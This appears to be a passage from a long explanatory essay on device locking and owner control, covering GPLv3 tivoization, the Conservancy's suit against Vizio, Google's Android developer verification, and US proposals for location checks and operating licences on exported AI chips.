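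In these cases the manufacturer responded to the clause by using older or different software, and kept the device locked. This gives some support to Corbet's argument that much of the industry might have left Linux if the kernel had adopted GPLv3, but a command shell is much easier to replace than a kernel. Denver Gingerich, who directs licence compliance at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free-software licences, has said that moving to a fully proprietary operating system is generally not practical for manufacturers. But he was talking about the duty to publish source code, which is a smaller burden on a company than opening its hardware. It is also unknown how many manufacturers left their devices open because of the clause, since devices without a lock don't lead to disputes.

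Some do so under GPLv2. A reader commenting on Corbet's article described wireless access points from the security company Sophos. Sophos publishes a signing key for owners to use, and owners can set the device to accept software signed with that key or to skip the signature check. The official firmware then either reverses the change or warns that the device is insecure.

### Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio

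The Conservancy bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found no source code with it. PPC Land reports that Vizio later supplied six versions of the code, none of which would fully compile, according to the complaint. In 2021 the Conservancy sued Vizio in California as a buyer, arguing that the GPL is a contract that benefits the people who receive the software. Vizio replied that only copyright holders could enforce the licence. A federal judge sent the case back to the state court in 2022, reasoning that copyright law gives nobody a right to receive source code, so a promise to provide it is separate from copyright.

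Vizio had a strong reason to want owners not to modify its televisions. In 2022 it made a gross profit of nearly $300 million from advertising and data, and $15 million from hardware. Owners who could change the software could remove the parts that track what they watch.

The case also reopened an old argument about GPLv2, which defines source code as including "the scripts used to control compilation and installation of the executable". Kühn, who now works at the Conservancy, takes "installation" to mean putting a changed program back on the machine it came from. He accepts that GPLv2 probably does not oblige a manufacturer to disclose any particular key, but he thinks it does require some method that works. He thinks a manufacturer could comply by letting the owner turn off the signature check permanently, even if the owner could never go back to the original software. In 2020 he asked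 the FSF to confirm this reading. John Sullivan, by then its executive director, agreed that owners must be able to build, install and repeatedly reinstall the copyleft parts, and added "run" to that list.

Corbet judged that most developers do not think tivoization violates GPLv2, and noted that the GNU Project does not claim it does. Kühn can accept that the GNU Project makes no such claim, because he uses "tivoization" more narrowly, for a device whose proprietary programs stop working after the owner changes the rest of the software.

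On 4 December 2025 Judge Sandy Leal issued a tentative ruling that Vizio owed the Conservancy the source code (Software Freedom Conservancy, *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC*, 2025). On 23 December she ruled for Vizio on a separate question, finding nothing in the licences that required it to let people reinstall modified code "while ensuring the devices remain operable". She said the source code had to be in a form that people could revise for use in other applications.

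Lawyers and campaigners read this ruling differently. The law firm Baker Botts, in its client note *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, takes it to mean that GPLv2 does not oblige companies to permit reinstallation at all. Software Freedom Conservancy replied in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) that Vizio had asked the court to reject a claim nobody had made. It compared a modified television to a Windows laptop on which the buyer installs Linux. The buyer expects Linux to run but doesn't expect Microsoft Word to keep working. The Conservancy also said that even GPLv3 does not require the whole device to keep working properly, which is hard to reconcile with Stallman's 2012 email.

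The order's wording favours the Conservancy, because it joins reinstallation to continued operation and does not decide whether GPLv2 requires reinstallation alone. But the Conservancy's complaint describes owners removing surveillance features and maintaining old televisions, and Corbet pointed out that they could do neither without a way to install their changes. He doubted that the judge would have decided the narrower question differently. The trial court's order does not bind other courts. For now, anyone who wants a clear right to install modified software has to rely on GPLv3, which the kernel does not use.

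The trial was due to start on 12 January 2026, but Leal took it off the calendar about an hour before a hearing on 8 January, according to Kühn's *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (2026). In February she left the main dispute to a jury. According to Baker Botts, the jury would have to consider whether buyers can enforce the licence and whether Vizio made a separate promise by offering the code in an on-screen menu. The court rescheduled the trial for 10 August, and the Conservancy expected a decision three to six months after it ended. No verdict appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

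### Android's developer verification

The largest current campaign over locked devices concerns phones. In August 2025 Google announced that it would block normal installation of apps from unregistered developers on certified Android devices, which run a Google-approved system. According to the campaign site Keep Android Open, developers who register must pay a fee, accept Google's terms, show government identification, give evidence of their signing key and list their apps. This comes closer than anything on the PC to Stallman's warning about operating systems that run only authorised programs, though Google registers developers rather than approving each program in advance.

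GPLv3 does not help here. NewPipe, a free app for watching YouTube, uses that licence, but the clause binds a company that supplies a program with a device, and Google does not supply NewPipe. NewPipe's developers have refused to register. Mehta (2026) reported in *NewPipe, other open-source apps are preparing users for Google's sideloading crackdown* that they were telling users how to get around the restrictions.

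The campaign's open letter had more than sixty signatories from over twenty countries by late April 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Keep Android Open*. They included the FSF, the FSFE, the EFF, the GrapheneOS Foundation and F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps. Groups outside the free-software movement also signed, including the European Consumer Organisation, the free-expression group Article 19 and companies such as the browser maker Brave. The Conservancy had joined in February. Stallman asked readers in 2002 to write to hardware manufacturers, whereas this campaign asks developers to boycott registration and users to complain to competition authorities. It also objects to developers losing their anonymity, since a dissident who writes an app may not be able to give her name safely.

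Google presents the rule as protection against harmful apps. Keep Android Open calls this a smokescreen, because Google already scans apps for malware and criminals can register too. This criticism goes too far, because registration could make it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name, though it would not make any program safer. The burden falls on honest developers who cannot or will not identify themselves.

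In March 2026 Google published details of an exception called the "advanced flow". The owner turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coercing her, enters her PIN, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. She can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. The coercion question and the delay make sense as a defence against fraudsters who talk victims into installing an app, a danger manufacturers had also raised against owner override. The exception still lets the owner override the phone's restrictions, but makes the process slow.

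The exception also means that the campaign's claim of a block with "no opt-out" is wrong as things stand. The campaign's better argument is that Google controls the exception. It runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without changing the operating system, so the company could later tighten or remove it on phones people already own. Stallman warned buyers about this kind of change in 2002.

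The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, reported that apps from participating stores now had to come from verified developers, and that owners could still install unregistered apps through the advanced flow. In November Google confirmed it would expand the rule worldwide in January 2027. The rule will eventually cover every source of apps, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*. An owner can avoid it altogether by installing GrapheneOS, if her phone supports it, but some bank apps will not run on that system.

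## Location checks and operating licences for AI chips, 2025 to 2026

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have still brought many in. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Members of Congress now want to use the chips themselves to enforce the restrictions. Their plans raise Stallman's old question about who a computer should take its orders from, but the owners are now mostly companies and a government makes the rules.

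The proposed controls affect a chip's owner in different ways. Location verification reveals where the chip is to someone else, but the chip works as before. Workload reports would also reveal something about its computations, such as whether the owner is training a large AI model. An operating licence goes furthest, because a chip without a valid one stops working, as it would with a kill switch, but without anyone having to send a command.

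### Timing a chip's reply

The main method of location verification uses a secret key that advanced AI chips already contain. As in remote attestation, a server sends the chip a random number to sign, but this server is at a known place and measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip's distance d and the round-trip time t must satisfy

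d ≤ (200 km per ms × t) / 2

A reply after 10 ms therefore means the chip is within 1,000 km. The chip is usually much closer, because routers and indirect cables add delay. An operator can make a chip look further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer.

A company in Kuala Lumpur might buy chips under a US export licence. If a server in Singapore, about 300 km away, gets replies from the chips in 5 ms, they must be within 500 km, assuming the signals travel over fibre. If someone ships the chips to Shenzhen, some 2,600 km from Singapore, replies over fibre would take at least 26 ms. The smuggler could not hide the move by leaving a relay computer in Kuala Lumpur, because only the chip can sign the replies. Extracting the chip's key would get around this, so the check depends on how well the chip protects its key. Radio signals are faster than signals in fibre, at nearly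 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would allow for 750 km instead of 500.

In his talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman from Illinois, proposed measuring from much closer, with a trusted device inside the data centre. The device might be a locked-down iPhone whose position satellites can confirm. A chip that replies within 10 microseconds is no more than a mile from the device, which could check 100,000 chips one at a time.

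Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, compared timing with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation. They judged only timing and physical inspection to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, their four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. But Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that timing has "serious limitations", and that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

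Supporters say the remote version is accurate to about 50 miles. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it requires a server fairly close to the chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips worked with ordinary Google cloud servers.

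A chip that never connects to a network sends no reply to a location check, which may be a reason to investigate but doesn't reveal where the chip is. Even a precise location doesn't show who is using the chip. It can be where its export licence says while a Chinese company uses it over the internet. The Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026.

### The Chip Security Act

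Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The first House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. It would also have ordered a study of "workload verification methods" and of ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. Commerce would have had to require any additional mechanism it found appropriate.

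The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text in March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, pointed out that the basic deadline had grown from 180 days to a year and that Commerce now "may", rather than "shall", require additional mechanisms later. In June Representative Bill Huizenga offered a very similar text for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It lets Commerce choose among several ways of showing that nobody has diverted a chip:

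- periodic audits or inventories on site
- periodic statements from a US-based company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- timing checks using secure software or firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip itself)
- any other method that gives "significant confidence"

The act no longer requires location verification. Rehman mainly objected that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would let an operator move chips before the inspectors arrive. Foster describes a data centre in Singapore that passed an inspection by Nvidia and was empty a week or two later.

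The June text applies only to data-centre products sent abroad and exempts chips in the United States. Nothing in it should "be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. The kill-switch wording means that Congress is not ordering kill switches. It does not ban them, although supporters have described it as a ban. Commerce could still consider one under its power to require "enhanced" mechanisms, or under existing export law, which the text doesn't change. A court might read the clause as a sign that Congress disapproved, but Congress could easily have written a clear prohibition.

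The Senate also took up the act. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed it among three chip bills due to join the Senate's defence bill. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chair, signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the final text could appear within days. The final wording may differ from the June version.

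### Foster's operating licences

Foster supports the act but thinks it doesn't go far enough, because detecting that a data centre has disappeared does not recover it. He wants each advanced chip to check for a current licence at startup and to run only if it finds one. It would check the licence's expiry date against a clock that its owner cannot reset. Foster says Nvidia's modules already have such a clock, inside a Trusted Platform Module, the kind of chip that Stallman campaigned against in 2002. The owner could renew every six months and work offline in between, so a chip stolen the day after a renewal might run for almost half a year.

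He wants the licences to help enforce reporting rules as well as curb smuggling. He expects governments to make companies report what they do with large groups of chips, and officials could refuse to renew the licence of anyone who stopped reporting. He gave Elon Musk as an example, so he evidently has American owners in mind as well as foreign ones. He plans to introduce a licensing bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review.

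Foster suggests splitting the signing key among six countries that control essential steps in chipmaking, so that no single government holds it and any four can issue a licence. The standard method hides the key in a cubic curve and gives each country one point on it. Any four points determine the curve, and therefore the key, but three reveal nothing about the key. Losing one or two countries, for example through an invasion of Taiwan, would not stop renewals, but any three acting together could block them.

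The plan needs a chip that runs only approved start-up code, because otherwise an owner could install code that skips the licence check. Foster called this one of the "delicate issues" he had not fully resolved, and compared it to an iPhone that nobody can jailbreak. Stallman objected to terms that could change after the sale, but Foster treated them as an advantage, because governments would have to negotiate over the conditions for a licence.

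A licence for domestic chips could also draw opposition from people who have little to do with free software. In 2025 Montana passed a "right to compute" law with support from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank. The law requires government limits on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A state law cannot override Congress, but the property and free-expression argument behind Montana's law applies better to Foster's licences than to a location check on exports.

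### Who objected

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over the H20, a weaker chip designed for legal sale in China. The regulator cited American calls for tracking and asked the company to explain alleged backdoor risks. It published no evidence of a backdoor, but its concern was reasonable in principle, because a lawful Chinese buyer would have had no say over a control that Washington added later. A year later, China's embassy in Washington objected to all three chip bills on different grounds. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, quotes the embassy's spokesman warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage".

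Nvidia answered the regulator in August 2025 with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers and create a single point of failure in hospitals, air-traffic control and other systems. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake, a comparison Stallman could have used. But Nvidia accepted monitoring software that customers run with their "knowledge and consent", so its argument applied more to operating licences than to the location checks then before Congress.

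The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the location checks. In July 2025 it and other trade groups asked for a technical review before any law was passed, and in March 2026 it called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him, though never in writing, that they could implement the checks.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law made the most detailed case against the 2025 bill. It argued that because American hospitals and government agencies use the same chips as foreign customers, an attacker who compromised the location system could learn where sensitive machines are, or perhaps disable them. It also argued that operators could fool some methods of checking location, and that confirming a chip is in Singapore doesn't show whether Google or a Chinese shell company has it.

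Nvidia and the Center both drew a lesson from the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 with a built-in way for police to read messages. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while shutting the police out. The Center wrongly described this flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor. Blaze's finding is better evidence that owners will evade a control than that hackers will exploit it.

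CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply from the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, answers several of these points well. A timing check can use the chip's existing attestation features, needs only a software update, and reveals nothing about the owner's models or data. Data centres cut off from the internet can choose inspections instead. The claim that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem is less convincing, because both House texts let Commerce verify locations itself and keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. New software can also introduce bugs, even on existing hardware.

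### Nvidia makes its own tool compulsory

In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, free, open-source software that customers can use to monitor their chips and prove the chips' identity and location. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that firms outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use the software. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* that the records would feed into Commerce Department audits.

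The timing suggests that political pressure mattered, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face several days of questioning in Congress over chips reaching China. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

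Nvidia did not adopt a kill switch, so it kept to most of its August 2025 post, but its approach to consent changed. Customers who must run the software to keep doing business with Nvidia know about it but haven't freely chosen it. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips by then, far fewer than the estimated number smuggled in two years, and smugglers have no reason to install it. It is useful for showing which of a known customer's chips have gone missing.

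In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an American reseller with customers in Malaysia said he worried about slower sales but would adopt the tool "by all means" if it helped get shipments approved. Stallman had expected PC buyers to accept restrictions in the same way.

### How the cases compare

| | Film on a PC | TiVo recorder | Location check | Operating licence |
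|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Household | Household | Data-centre company abroad | Data-centre company, possibly anywhere |
| Rule-maker | Film company | TiVo | US government or Nvidia | One or more governments |
| Purpose | Prevent copying | Keep control of the recorder's software | Detect smuggling | Stop smuggled chips and enforce rules on AI |
| Leverage over an owner who refuses | No film | Recorder stops working normally | Investigation or loss of future supplies | Chip stops |

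A company that buys thousands of chips has lawyers, engineers and some bargaining power, unlike a household buying a recorder, so its case for protection is weaker. A small rental firm in Malaysia, however, may have little more choice than the household. It could buy from Huawei, but Huawei's chips are less capable. China's government has more leverage than any single buyer because it can discourage a whole market from buying American chips.

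Stallman's objection still applies when a government rather than a film company sets the rules, because his warnings covered governments too. A government is accountable to voters in a way that a film company is not, but foreign chip owners cannot vote in American elections. Foster's split key is partly meant to address other countries' distrust of the US government.

Controls on AI chips differ from the ones Stallman opposed mainly in their purpose. If a film company's controls on a PC fail, someone can copy a film. Supporters of chip controls fear that a failure would strengthen China's military or let a company train a dangerous AI system unobserved. Stallman's examples mostly concern what people may read, copy or keep on their own machines, where the owner's freedom does little harm to others. Someone can therefore accept his conclusion about films and consistently reject it for AI chips.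 Even so, a serious purpose justifies only the control it requires. Catching smugglers may justify a location check, but it doesn't by itself justify reports on every owner's work.

### GPLv3 and Nvidia's signed firmware

Free-software developers have struggled with locked Nvidia chips for more than a decade. Volunteers wrote Nouveau, a free driver for Nvidia chips, largely by working out how the hardware behaved. Graphics cards that Nvidia began selling in 2014 would not run important firmware without the company's signature, so the volunteers could no longer write their own and had to wait for Nvidia to release signed files. Nvidia did not release the files for controlling clock speed, so Nouveau ran many cards far below their full performance.

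In 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, partly under GPLv2. By then it had moved much of the driver's work into proprietary, signed firmware that runs on a processor inside the chip. Nouveau can now load that firmware and run newer cards at full speed. This gives users a fast driver they can change, but Nvidia still decides what runs on the inner processor. That makes the parking-brake comparison in its 2025 post awkward, because although a signature check is not a kill switch, it does mean that the manufacturer keeps a signing key that the buyer never gets.

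GPLv3 does not apply to this firmware, because Nvidia licenses it on its own terms. Even if Nvidia released its own code under GPLv3, the licence would not bind the company, because a copyright holder does not need a licence to distribute its own work.

If a chipmaker instead built its firmware from other people's GPLv3 code, the clause against tivoization would not cover a data-centre chip, which is not a User Product, but it would probably cover a gaming card with the same firmware. If a law also required firmware that owners could not change, GPLv3 would make no exception, because it bars anyone who cannot meet both sets of obligations from distributing the program at all. The chipmaker would probably switch to other code, as Apple seems to have done with Bash.

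### Would open firmware answer the objection?

Publishing the design and firmware would ease the fear of hidden functions, which is part of what worries China's regulator and Nvidia's customers. If owners could build the firmware from source and get exactly the file that Nvidia signed, they could check that a location tool did nothing else. Publication wouldn't satisfy Stallman's objection, because owners, like TiVo buyers, could read the code but couldn't run a changed version.

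Location checks, though, may not need the lock. The timing argument requires a key that never leaves the chip and a circuit that signs with it, regardless of what software the chip is running. If the hardware kept the key away from all firmware, the owner could rewrite all of that firmware and still could not make a signal from Shenzhen arrive sooner. She could refuse to answer, and the authorities could then send an inspector. A chip with Schoen's owner override, which would let her misreport her software, could still prove where it was. Current chips may not separate the key from the firmware this completely, so this is a possibility for designers, not a description of Nvidia's products.

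Such a check would also meet one of Stallman's criteria, because it does not tell other computers what software a machine is running. He might still object to the tracking. He refuses to carry a mobile phone, partly because the network can track its owner, but the location of a rack in a data centre reveals much less about anyone's movements.

Workload reports and operating licences are harder to reconcile with an owner's control. A government that distrusts the owner can't rely on a report if the owner can change the software that writes it. A designer could put the licence check into fixed circuitry and leave all the firmware open, but the owner would still need permission to switch on the machine. Splitting the signing key among six countries would make it harder for one government to abuse the power to withhold licences, but the owner would still have no share of the key.
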